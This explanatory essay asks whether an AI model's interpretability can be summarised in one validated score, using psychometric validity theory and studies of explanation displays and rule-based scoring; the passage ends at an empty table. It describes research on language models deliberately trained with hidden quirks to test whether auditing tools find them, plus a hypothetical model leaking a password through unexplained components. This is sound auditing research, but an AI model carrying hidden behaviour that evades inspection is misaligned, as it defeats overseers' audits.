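# Can a model's interpretability be summarized in a single validated score?

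## What it takes to validate a score

An AI model's interpretability is how well people can understand why it does what it does, from its internal workings or through explanations. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers that a training process adjusts until the network produces useful text. Nobody writes the rules a trained network follows, so engineers who want to know why it gave a particular answer have to study it, somewhat as a biologist studies an organism. Researchers have built many tools for this, and some have proposed summarizing the results in one score per model.

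A single interpretability score would have practical uses. Researchers could use it to compare two models, or to check whether a new training method makes models easier to understand. A legislature could write a threshold into law, as many do for vehicle emissions. A hospital choosing between two products could read the score off a label without employing anyone who knows how neural networks work. AI evaluation already relies heavily on scores of this kind. Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity* that decisions to deploy AI agents, safety certifications and claims of regulatory compliance all rest on benchmark scores, which are results on standard sets of test tasks.

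Developer transparency, which is how much a company discloses about its model's data, training, testing and use, is separate from interpretability. A company could disclose all of this about a model that nobody understands, including its own staff, or disclose nothing about a small model whose every step an outsider with access could trace. A buyer who mistakes a rating of the company's transparency for a rating of the model's interpretability will be misled.

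### Features, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A feature is a direction or unit inside a network that responds to some pattern in the input. When a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Movement along one direction may correspond to something a person can name. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, that became active when the text was about the Golden Gate Bridge. Individual units rarely match a nameable pattern this closely, and many respond to several unrelated things.

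A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on a model's activations to separate such mixed signals. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, nearly all zero, then uses the nonzero ones to compute an approximation x̂ of x. A common version minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers choose λ and the size of the dictionary (the full list of available features), so two people studying the same model can find different features. A language model can then write a short explanation of each feature. An automated interpretability score measures how well that explanation lets a language model predict when the feature is active.

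A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that is enough to perform a given task, such as adding two numbers. To test a proposed circuit, researchers typically disable everything outside it, for instance by replacing the activations there with uninformative values, and check whether the network can still do the task.

### Constructs, reliability and validity

Psychologists have argued for about a century over how to tell whether a test measures what its makers intend. Psychometrics, the discipline that grew out of this debate, studies how to connect observable things, such as answers to test questions, with constructs, which are properties like intelligence or depression that nobody can observe directly. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) applied the principles of validity not only to people's scores but also to scores for objects and institutions,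 including the quality of artistic products and school dropout rates.

Reliability is how far a score stays the same when only arbitrary conditions of measurement change. The accepted definition, which Borsboom and Molenaar (2015), in *Psychometrics*, trace to work of the 1960s, is a ratio of variances. Let each observed score X be the sum of a true score T, the average one would get over endless repetitions, and an unrelated error E. Then:

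reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

Reliability is the share of the variance in a set of scores that comes from stable differences between the things measured. If the scores of a group of models have a variance of 100, and 20 of that comes from accidents such as which sentences the tester sampled, reliability is 0.8. The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates a ratio of this kind. Because the ratio depends on how much the things measured really differ, reliability is a property of a set of scores, not of the test itself. A score that reliably distinguishes a tiny model from a huge one may not help distinguish two competing flagship models.

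The reliability a score needs depends on the decisions it will inform. For scores used to decide deployment or compliance, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among raters that corrects for chance, and accepts 0.67 for exploratory work. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement figure.

Borsboom and Molenaar report that psychometricians disagree about both what validity refers to and how to establish it. The textbook definition is that a test is valid if it measures what it should. A workable definition of validity, close to Messick's, is the extent to which evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of a score.

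Messick describes two ways a score can fall short. The first is construct underrepresentation, in which the test misses important parts of the construct. An interpretability score would have this problem if it covered single features but ignored how the network combines them. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, in which something other than the construct moves the score. For example, an explanation score might go up when the explanations get longer. A score can be highly reliable and still have either problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of both in trials of AI tools, where superficial fluency or verbosity can raise a person's marks with no gain in skill.

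### Evidence that a score measures its construct

Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct. The thermometer is a familiar case, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes its history. People first judged heat by touch, and the first reason to take the thermometer seriously was that its mercury expanded roughly in step with what they felt. It later proved a better measure than touch. Observers agreed on the readings, samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading each time, and the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why the mercury expanded. This is an encouraging precedent for an interpretability score because it began with a vague notion and a poor first yardstick. Human judgments of how well one understands a model could serve as the first yardstick for such a score, as touch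 did for the thermometer.

Discriminant evidence shows that a score does not track things other than the construct, and that those things alone cannot produce a good score. In one early study, ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voice quality had a correlation of .63, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, cite this as an example of the halo effect, in which a general impression of a person influences every rating, so the intelligence ratings did not measure intelligence alone.

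Criterion evidence shows that a score predicts an outcome people care about. Cronbach and Meehl observe that an employer does not care whether an applicant can arrange blocks, but a block test score may predict something the employer does care about. For interpretability, an obvious criterion is whether people find a model's faults.

Campbell and Fiske turned convergence and discrimination into a procedure. The researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and tabulates every correlation. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method. Real data often failed this test. When schoolchildren rated their peers, courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, but peer ratings of courtesy correlated at .13 with a word-association test of courtesy, so the method accounted for far more than the trait did.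 In another case, three parts of a social intelligence test correlated with one another at .30, .23 and .31, and with the matching parts of an ordinary mental alertness test at .31, .48 and .47. These results gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability. Two interpretability scores that both use a language model as judge may likewise agree because of the judge.

The procedure also puts reliability and validity on one scale, which runs from agreement between nearly identical measurements (reliability) to agreement between very different measurements of the same thing (validity). Rerunning an SAE test on a fresh sample of text is at the reliability end, and comparing the test's result with how well human engineers predict the model's behaviour is near the validity end.

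Validity comes in degrees, and one can sometimes bound it. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, a supposed creativity test correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity. Squaring the correlation gives the shared variance, so at least 16 percent of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, 36 percent is a tentative lower bound on the relevant part. The relevant share then lies between 36 and 84 percent, which is a wide range but more informative than a verdict of "valid".

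Experiments can further narrow down what a score measures. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of coaching. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, that supports the test, but if it improves only test-taking, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. A developer who tunes a model to improve a published interpretability score is running a similar experiment, even if no one records the outcome.

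### Reflective and formative measurement

How to validate a score depends on how its indicators, the separate measurements that go into it, relate to the construct. In reflective measurement, one underlying property causes the indicators to move together. For example, dominant people tend to interrupt, give orders and take charge of meetings, so someone who does one of these is more likely to do the others. Each indicator can be written as yᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ, where η is the property, λᵢ is how strongly it affects that indicator, and εᵢ is error.

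In formative measurement, the designers define the quantity as a weighted sum of indicators they choose, c = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x is an indicator and each w is its weight. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies*, a guide to judging health questionnaires, gives the example of a stress scale that asks about job loss, a death in the family and divorce. These events plausibly add to stress, but there is no reason to expect people who have lost a job to be divorced as well.

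Correlations among indicators therefore cannot validate a formative score. For example, an index might add up ratings for feature explanations, known circuits and how faithfully the model's written reasoning matches its behaviour. If the designers picked these because together they make up what the designers mean by interpretability, zero correlation among the three does not count against the index. High correlation does not support the index, and may only show that it counts one thing several times. Even for reflective scores, Cronbach and Meehl cautioned that high internal consistency can lower validity, since it supports the score only where the theory of the trait calls for it.

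Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, says a formative score needs evidence that its indicators are relevant, cover what the score is meant to cover, and do not largely duplicate one another. It also needs evidence that the total relates to outside quantities as it should and that dropping one indicator does not change the result much. Changing the weights or the list of indicators changes what the score means. Kruasom also separates a plain weighted sum from a model in which the indicators cause a further variable, η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ, where ζ stands for causes the designers left out, so the indicators no longer fully define the construct. Some methodologists reject formative measurement because they doubt that it makes sense to treat measures as causes of what they measure. Anyone proposing an interpretability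 score has to say whether it is reflective or formative, because a reflective score needs evidence that its indicators share a common cause, while a formative score needs a justification for the indicators it includes.

### Whether validity belongs to the test or to its use

For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of stated relations between the construct, other constructs and things we can observe. Researchers validate a test by deriving predictions from the network and checking whether they hold. They first need some agreement on what the construct means. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean assaulting people and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that persuades one of them that a test works will persuade the other that it does not. People also use "interpretability" differently, so they have the same problem.

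Messick widened validity into a single judgment about the meaning of scores and the actions people base on them, with the social consequences of testing among the evidence. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued that the field had gone wrong, and that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this account, correlations with other attributes are irrelevant to validity, and researchers should study how the attribute produces the scores. If there is no single attribute of interpretability inside a model, no test of it can be valid by this definition, even if the score is useful.

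The educational researcher Michael Kane took a more pragmatic approach. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990), he argued that the evidence needed depends on the details of the proposed interpretation. On this view, one validates the claims people want to make with a score, rather than the score itself, by laying out those claims as an argument and checking each step.

Suppose a testing firm draws 500 features from an SAE for a company's model. One language model writes an explanation of each feature, and another uses the explanations to predict when the features are active. The predictions score 0.72 on average. A regulator proposes to license models that score above 0.70.

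The observed result is 0.72, assuming that the firm applied its scoring rule correctly. The first inference is from this result to the expected result across other samples of features, other explainer models and other training runs of the SAE, none of which should matter. Reliability studies help test this inference. If a different explainer would have produced 0.64, the company got its licence because of which explainer the firm chose.

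The second inference goes from the expected result to the construct, which is how far people can understand the model. Even a perfect average over every feature and explainer measures only how well explanations predict feature activity. The inference therefore assumes that the features capture most of what drives the model's behaviour, and that explanations good enough for a language model are good enough for people. Convergent, discriminant and criterion evidence bear on this inference.

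The last inference is from the construct to the decision. Even if the score measures interpretability, the regulator needs a reason to set the threshold at 0.70 rather than 0.60, an estimate of the harm from licensing or refusing the wrong models, and some idea of how developers will respond once a licence depends on the score.

Strong evidence for one step doesn't support the next, but a modest use needs a shorter argument. A researcher who only wants to know which of two SAEs yields features that language models explain better, on the same model, can stop after the first inference. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects to using one word for both ends of the chain, because supporting what a score means and supporting its use are different tasks that require different methods. For the invented rating, this would clearly separate the decision from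 the steps before it, but the regulator would have to answer the same questions either way.

The losses from weak steps also compound. In Caban's example, a test of AI agents loses 30 percent of the valid signal when designers generate the tasks, 20 percent when they simulate the users and 25 percent at the judging stage, which leaves 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42 percent. The calculation assumes that the losses are independent, and Caban offers it as a rough bound rather than a theorem.

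### Nomological networks for AI

Several papers from 2026 return to the oldest of these ideas and apply it to AI. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares the three traditions and sides with Cronbach and Meehl. Borsboom's account requires that capabilities such as reasoning really exist inside a language model, which is hard to show, and Messick and Kane's approach gives little help in working out what "reasoning" means. Freiesleben proposes that researchers state the network before they write any test, then build and check tests of narrow tasks, then combine these and compare the correlations with the network. If the correlations conflict with the network, researchers must revise either the tests or the theory. No rule determines which, though Freiesleben would suspect the tests first. AI researchers can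 easily run another benchmark on the same models, while psychologists struggle to get the same people to sit dozens of tests. This advantage is smaller for interpretability scores, because many of them require a new SAE or a new search for circuits in every model.

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) illustrates such a check at full scale. Its system, Chiron, infers people's psychological traits from records such as essays and social-media posts. The researchers compared 150 relationships among 60 constructs, drawn from published studies, with the correlations among Chiron's scores. Across three datasets, the two sets of figures correlated at 0.81 to 0.82 and agreed on direction in 91 to 93 percent of cases. Interpretability research has no comparable stock of established correlations, so anyone proposing a score would first have to commit to the correlations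 it should show. For example, a score might have to rise with the share of planted faults that auditors find and stay the same when only the writing style of the explanations changes.

*The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a paper for economists, argues that AI makes that commitment more pressing. When a language model can produce a dozen candidate measures in an afternoon, the researcher has to define the construct precisely enough to choose among them. AI can help test the candidates, but it cannot determine which one answers the research question.

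Freiesleben finds the evidence so far too thin to meet Borsboom's demand in neural networks, even though researchers can open up a network and intervene on its parts more easily than they can with a person. The mechanisms they have isolated mostly concern narrow things, such as facts about Paris or the addition of numbers, rather than broad capabilities like reasoning. Interpretability is even harder to tie to a mechanism, because how well people can understand a model depends not only on structures inside it, such as circuits, but also on who they are, what tools they have and what they want to know. Finding the circuit for addition does not reveal a single quantity that would raise or lower all interpretability scores together.

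## Whether interpretability is one property

A single score is easiest to defend if interpretability is one property that models have in different amounts, as objects have different masses. Researchers have doubted this for at least ten years. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers used the word for several distinct ideas, often without defining it, and concluded that a claim about a model's interpretability means little until its author defines the term. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes the term as ill-defined and objects that researchers often treat interpretability as one property, even though it has several aspects and is partly subjective.

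### What people mean by the word

Lipton separates understanding how a model works from getting useful explanations out of it afterwards. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, a node in a decision tree might pick out patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs, one can prove that training reaches a single solution. Lipton notes that deep neural networks have no such guarantee.

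A post-hoc explanation describes a prediction after the model has made it, for example with a sentence, a heat map over an image, or similar past cases. It need not reveal how the model works. People explain their own decisions this way, even though nobody can simulate or decompose a brain.

A model can do well on one aspect of interpretability and badly on another. To match a deep network's accuracy, a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs, which make it less decomposable, though it remains algorithmically transparent. The deep network takes in raw data that people recognize but offers no guarantee about training. Even a weight with an obvious label can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination may suggest that it raises or lowers the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age.

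*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) takes a different view, on which a simulatable model is always decomposable and algorithmically transparent too. If so, the three properties would form ordered levels, and a score could report a model's level. A formula that adds twice column A to three times column B is a counterexample if the owner of the data has removed the column names. Anyone can still compute its output by hand, even though nobody can say what its parts mean. One could refuse to call this formula simulatable, but that only builds decomposability into the definition of simulatability. Post-hoc explanations don't fit into these levels, because people can produce them for models that have none of the three properties.

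Simulatability and decomposability also have no standard measure. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested simulatability by asking survey respondents for a formula's output, and decomposability by asking them how the formula behaves as one variable changes.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and describes three kinds of test for it. The most direct has real users do a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and checks whether the explanations help them find errors or new facts. A test that is easier to run gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output. The easiest to run uses no people and measures a stand-in for interpretability, such as the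 number of rules in the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a stand-in appropriate mainly once experiments with people have validated it.

Explanations also differ in faithfulness (how well they reflect what the model did) and readability (how easily people can follow them). Lipton warns that a developer who optimizes explanations to please people may end up with plausible but misleading ones, and compares this to admissions officers who attribute decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason is race or gender. Even without such pressure, people's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its value. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested whether five explanation methods helped people predict a model's behaviour. Only two clearly did, each in one setting, and users' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help.

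### Requirements for models built to be interpretable

Some developers now try to build interpretability into a language model during training, which forces them to say what they are building in. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs. They want a user to be able to trace any output to the parts of the input that mattered, to the human-understandable concepts inside the model that contributed, and to training examples that the model represents as similar. (They do not claim that those examples caused the output.)

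For concepts, the tracing is a sum. Let ℓ be the score the model gives to a candidate word before choosing what to write. Then:

ℓ = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ + ρ

Each φ is the contribution of one named concept to the score, and ρ is the residual, the part that no named concept accounts for.

Madsen and colleagues formally define inherent interpretability only relative to a stated kind of tracing, a set of interventions (such as hiding a word or turning a concept up), a set of written descriptions, an error tolerance and a minimum share of the prediction that the named parts must cover. A model must then meet five conditions. Causal faithfulness requires that the named parts belong to the computation that produces the output, that the tracing predict the effect of each intervention, and that the interventions resemble situations from the model's training. Semantic faithfulness requires that the descriptions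 be accurate and that the named parts cover enough of the prediction. A model can have one kind of faithfulness without the other. For example, if a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, the tracing may predict exactly what happens when someone changes the variable, even though the label describes only part of what the variable encodes.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, also avoids a single measure. It proposes five dimensions for evaluating claims in the field and distinguishes six research orientations with different goals.

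### The argument against a single score

That there are several meanings does not rule out a single score, since a developer could pick one. A more serious objection applies whichever meaning one picks:

1. Interpretability is a relation between a model, a tool for studying it, a reader and a purpose.
2. Which of two models is more interpretable can change when the tool, the reader or the purpose changes.
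3. So a number that belongs to the model alone is undefined.

Any definition of interpretability that mentions people, including Doshi-Velez and Kim's, makes it a relation between a model and its readers. A structural definition, such as the number of rules in a model, avoids this because the count is the same for every reader. But someone must then show that models with fewer rules are easier to understand, which requires testing readers on tasks. Structural counts are also hard to compare across kinds of model. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (typical examples to which it compares new cases).

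The claim about rankings is an empirical one, and it is stronger than it may look. It is not enough that scores depend on the tool, since a better tool might add ten points to every model and leave their order alone. Write the score of model m under conditions c, where c is a combination of tool, reader and purpose, as:

S(m, c) = μ + a(m) + b(c) + d(m, c)

Here μ is the overall average, a(m) is how far model m lies above or below it across all conditions, b(c) is how easy conditions c are for every model, and d(m, c) is what model m gains or loses under conditions c specifically. Only d can change the order of two models from one set of conditions to another. If d is small compared with the differences in a, one number per model is a good summary. If d is large, the number mostly reflects which conditions the tester chose.

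### When the purpose changes

The best experiments on changing the purpose are in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018). Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Each participant saw a model that used either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or eight, with its weights either visible ("clear") or hidden ("black box"). The researchers constrained the two-feature and eight-feature models to make the same predictions on the apartments used for comparison, so only the presentation differed.

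The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of them in a comparison group with no model. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model saw twelve more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction m, and then estimated the price themselves. The gap between m and their guess measures how well they could simulate the model. The gap between m and their own estimate measures how closely they followed it. Following the model was usually wise on ordinary apartments, because it was more accurate than the participants. The last two apartments were unusual and the model overpriced them, so a large gap between m and a participant's own estimate meant that the participant had caught the mistake.

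People who saw the clear two-feature model simulated it much better than everyone else (p < 0.001), and average simulation error differed by $129,000 between the best and worst displays. They said they were more confident in the model, but they did not follow its predictions significantly more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did (p = 0.5). The clear displays also made people worse at catching the model's most blatant mistake, a price of $1.5 million for a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms (p = 0.003). People with the clear two-feature model estimated its price at $1.48 million on average.

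A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave closely matching results. In a third, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of the clear displays disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that visible weights had distracted people from the odd apartments, and that people who simulated the model well had also anchored on its inflated price. So in the fourth experiment they dropped the guessing step and warned half of the 800 participants when an apartment was unusual. The clear display again made people worse at catching mistakes when they got no warning, but the warning left no significant difference between the clear and black-box displays.

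These results are hard to reconcile with a single score for the displays. People with the clear two-feature display were the best at simulating the model, but the display made no detectable difference to how well they followed it, and they were worse at catching its errors than people with a black box. People with the clear eight-feature display were the worst at simulation, so more information did not always help. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues still regard interpretability as a construct behind these outcomes, but add that different factors may influence the outcomes differently. Interpretability could still be one property if visible weights improved understanding and separately overloaded attention, and the warning experiment fits that account. Even so, someone choosing a display would need to know which outcome the score predicts. The participants were all laypeople and the models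 were all linear, so specialists who study a language model might show a different pattern.

### When the tool changes

Researchers can check whether rankings depend on the tool by using model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular odd behaviour so that others can test whether their tools detect it. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues trained 61 model organisms from two small language models. Each had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. The researchers used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that, within each family, the models showed their quirk at nearly the same rate. They then trained another 96 models, called students, on text generated by quirky models.

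They tried four tools. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In activation steering, researchers exaggerate the change that training made to the activations and read what the model then writes. The logit lens translates activations at an intermediate layer into the words they would favour if the model stopped there, and the Jacobian lens is a corrected version that works better in early layers. For the oracle and steering, a language model that had not been told the quirk had to guess it from the results.

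How easily the tools revealed a model's quirk depended heavily on how the model acquired it. With activation oracles, the guesses were right 41.1 percent of the time for the directly trained models and 16.3 percent for students. Quirks that the researchers blended into the developer's original training were often harder to find than quirks they added afterwards. A defender of a single score can accept these results, because the models may really differ in interpretability, and a good score should reflect that. Some of the results also look stable, since shuffling the training data in the cake family changed the scores only slightly.

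The changes in ranking are harder to reconcile with a single score. Training methods that produced the most interpretable models under one tool, quirk or base model often did not under another. The ranking also depended on the layer. The table gives logit-lens scores for five versions of the submarine model at its last two layers. Each score is the average total probability the lens assigns to quirk-related words among its 100 highest-ranked words.

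| How the model acquired the quirk | Second-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training, as part of the original training | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Preference training afterwards, with unrelated data | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Preference training afterwards, quirk data only | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Example conversations, with unrelated data | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Example conversations, quirk data only | 0.003 | 0.687 |

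The model trained only on example conversations ranks last at one layer and first at the next, even though the weights and the tool are the same. No layer always works best. Steering worked better at the middle layer for Italian food and at later layers for submarines. The researchers therefore reported each model's best layer, which is sensible, but this choice affects the score.

Activation oracles also gave the Italian food models very different scores when the original model, from before the quirk training, was available, but roughly equal scores when it wasn't. Many commercial models have no natural "before" version, so a ranking that relies on one may not carry over to them. The study is also limited because its models have only about a billion parameters, its quirks are harmless, and Szablewski and colleagues tested just one purpose, finding a planted behaviour.

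Neither set of experiments compared different kinds of reader. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that what people need from an explanation depends on their expertise and how much time they have, since a doctor at a bedside has minutes while a scientist may have days. This is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis. There is therefore a good case that rankings change with the purpose and the tool, and whether they also change with the reader is mostly untested.

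### The reply from standard conditions

Even if rankings do change, a single score could still be possible. A car's fuel consumption depends on the driver, the road and the load, yet regulators publish a figure for each model of car because they test them all on the same driving cycle. Someone could likewise fix the tool, the reader and the purpose, and S(m, c) would then depend only on the model. One well-defined example, from Doshi-Velez and Kim, is how well a decision tree with a depth below four helps doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States.

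This reply succeeds against the argument as stated, because the argument shows only that a score must be reported with its test conditions. But buyers and regulators will use the score under other conditions, as drivers do with fuel figures. It will be useful to them only if models that do well on the test also do well elsewhere, which depends on how large d is.

Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a way to test whether interpretability is one property, using a table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and people's performance in the cells. Researchers would then use statistics to look for a few hidden dimensions that reproduce most of the table. If one dimension were enough, a single score would lose little, but the more dimensions it took, the more a single score would leave out. Filling the table would be expensive, since each cell requires an experiment in a real application,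 and the columns would have to be models instead of explanation methods to show whether one score can summarize a model's interpretability.

Some evidence supports treating interpretability as a single dimension. Madsen and colleagues found that all their interpretability metrics improved together as they increased training compute. Larger models predicted concepts more accurately, separated named concepts more cleanly from unnamed ones, sent more of each prediction through the named ones and matched their labels better. Some interpretability measures for vision models also agree with one another. However, Steerling-8B's designers trained it to have these qualities, and scale improves many things at once, so the metrics could rise together with scale but still disagree across models of the same size.

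A list of three rules is easier to understand than a large language model for nearly any reader and purpose, so any reasonable score will rank it higher. A single score is most doubtful when each of two models is easier to understand for some readers or purposes, as may well be the case when a buyer compares two competing language models.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a decision tree has 10,000 nodes, each with a simple yes-or-no question, such as whether a loan applicant earns more than a certain amount. If the tree is well balanced, it has about 10,000 endpoints, and reaching any of them takes at most 14 questions. At five seconds a question, a person can trace one decision in about a minute, but reading the whole tree would take about 14 hours, and nobody would remember it. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) notes more generally that a model can have so many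 simple rules that a person can't work out its decision by thought alone. Lipton suggests splitting simulatability in two for this reason, with one version based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction.

The tree is very interpretable to an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused a loan, but hardly interpretable to an auditor who wants to understand the bank's whole policy. If the auditor only wants to know whether postcode ever affects the outcome, the tree is easy to interpret again, because a computer can search all 10,000 nodes in an instant. Standard conditions can account for this if they specify the question and the tool. A score that averaged the applicant's question with the auditor's would not describe how interpretable the tree is to either of them.

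Suppose a model scores 40 in March and 70 in September because a research group released a better tool in between, although the model's weights stayed the same. If interpretability means how well people can understand the model now, the rise is real and the score needs a date. If it means how well people could ever understand the model, its interpretability did not change, and both scores were lower bounds on a quantity that nobody can measure directly. Both readings are coherent, but they have different implications for a regulator. Under the first, a model that failed in March can pass in September without any work by its developer. A low score under the second may be due to weak tools rather than to the model.

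A regulator could keep scores comparable over the years by keeping the March tool as the standard, but the scores would gradually become a worse measure of what an engineer with up-to-date tools could find out. Publishing new scores for old models whenever the standard tool changes would help, as long as developers still make those models available. The new tool might also change the ranking if it suits some models better than others.

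*Nearly every feature has a name, but the remainder drives the behaviour that matters.* Suppose people can accurately describe 99 percent of a model's features, and these account for most of what it writes. Someone then tries to trick the model into revealing a password. In the terms Madsen and colleagues use, the named concepts together contribute −1 to the score for revealing it, so a reader who looked only at them would expect the model to refuse. But the residual contributes +4, and the total of 3 is enough for the model to reveal the password.

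An average can almost completely hide a failure confined to a few outputs. If the named concepts account for 95.1 percent of the prediction in 9,990 outputs and for none of it in the 10 that involve passwords, average coverage is still 95.0 percent. Reporting the residual for each output, as Madsen and colleagues require, would reveal the gap to anyone who examined the password outputs. A score could also use the worst case or give more weight to dangerous behaviour, but its designers would have to decide in advance which behaviours count as dangerous.

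Fixing the purpose helps much less here than it did with the tree, because an auditor often wants to find faults that nobody has anticipated. Testers can still define a score by planting faults and counting how many the auditor finds, but that score is hard to extrapolate. Szablewski and colleagues found that their tools detected the same behaviour easily or hardly at all, depending on how the researchers had trained it into the model. A fault that arises by accident in ordinary training may resemble neither the easy cases nor the hard ones.

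## How interpretability scores are calculated

Most interpretability scores begin with parts of a model, such as rules, features or circuits, because a whole language model is too large to examine at once. Whoever designs the score chooses the parts p₁ to pₙ, a rule s that gives each part a number, and a way A of combining the numbers:

S = A(s(p₁), s(p₂), …, s(pₙ))

A is usually an average, a sum or a count. Anything in the model that is not on the list of parts cannot affect S, and an average can hide a few bad parts among many good ones. The password example had both problems.

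### Weighted formulas for simple models

Some models consist entirely of if-then rules, such as "if income is above $50,000 and there are no past defaults, predict repayment". Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, score the algorithms that produce such rules from data. Their score combines three quantities, each normally between 0 and 1:

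predictivity = 1 − L(g) / L(h)

stability = 2|R ∩ R′| / (|R| + |R′|)

simplicity = ℓₘᵢₙ / ℓ

L(g) is the error of the model, and L(h) is the error of a naive baseline that always predicts the average or the most common answer. R and R′ are the rule sets that the algorithm produces from two independent samples of data. Stability is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no rules. Two samples almost never produce the same income cut-off, so Margot and Luta sort values into bins and count two rules as the same if their cut-offs fall in the same bins. ℓ is the total number of conditions in all the rules, and ℓₘᵢₙ is the lowest such total among the algorithms in the comparison.

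The final score is a weighted sum of the scores for accuracy, stability and simplicity. Margot and Luta gave each a weight of one third in their comparison of algorithms. The SIRUS algorithm had the highest final score on all six datasets with numerical outcomes. RuleFit was the most accurate, but it was neither stable nor simple.

An algorithm's simplicity is measured relative to the other algorithms in the comparison, so adding another algorithm can reverse the ranking of two that have not changed. Suppose A and B have the values below, and we add an algorithm C whose rules have only 6 conditions in total.

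| | Predictivity | Stability | Conditions | Score without C | Score with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 20 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Margot and Luta say that their score makes sense only within the set of algorithms being compared. They suggest a survey to find the largest rule set people would accept, which could provide a fixed reference point.

They argue that accuracy gives people confidence in a model, stability makes it robust, and simplicity makes it easy to understand and audit. They conclude that an algorithm that does well on all three is interpretable in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense. But only simplicity concerns how easily a person can follow the rules. A rule list that predicts badly can be as easy to read as one that predicts well, yet it gets a lower score. Stability is a property of the algorithm, and someone reading a finished rule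 list can't tell whether another sample would have produced the same one.

The rules are the whole model, so this score covers all of it. However, the score does not capture how the rules fit together. Twelve rules with one condition each have the same total as one rule with twelve conditions. The total also does not reflect that RuleFit adds up the contributions of every rule that applies to a case, while the reader of a decision tree follows a single path. The formula does not extend to language models, which have no list of rules to count.

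### Expert scorecards and written reasoning

A scorecard can cover any kind of model because it relies on people's ratings. *AI Explainability Scorecard* (Novack, 2025), published by the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, proposes five criteria. Faithfulness is whether an explanation reflects what the model did, and comprehensibility is whether non-technical users can understand it. Consistency is whether similar inputs get similar explanations, accessibility is how easily people can obtain and use explanations, and optimization clarity is whether explanations help engineers improve the system. A rater marks each criterion from 1 (a strong no) to 5 (a strong yes). Novack, a product manager at a company that helps businesses add explanations to AI systems, rated five types of system. Each type's overall score equals the unweighted average of its marks.

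| Type of system | Faithfulness | Comprehensibility | Consistency | Accessibility | Optimization clarity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
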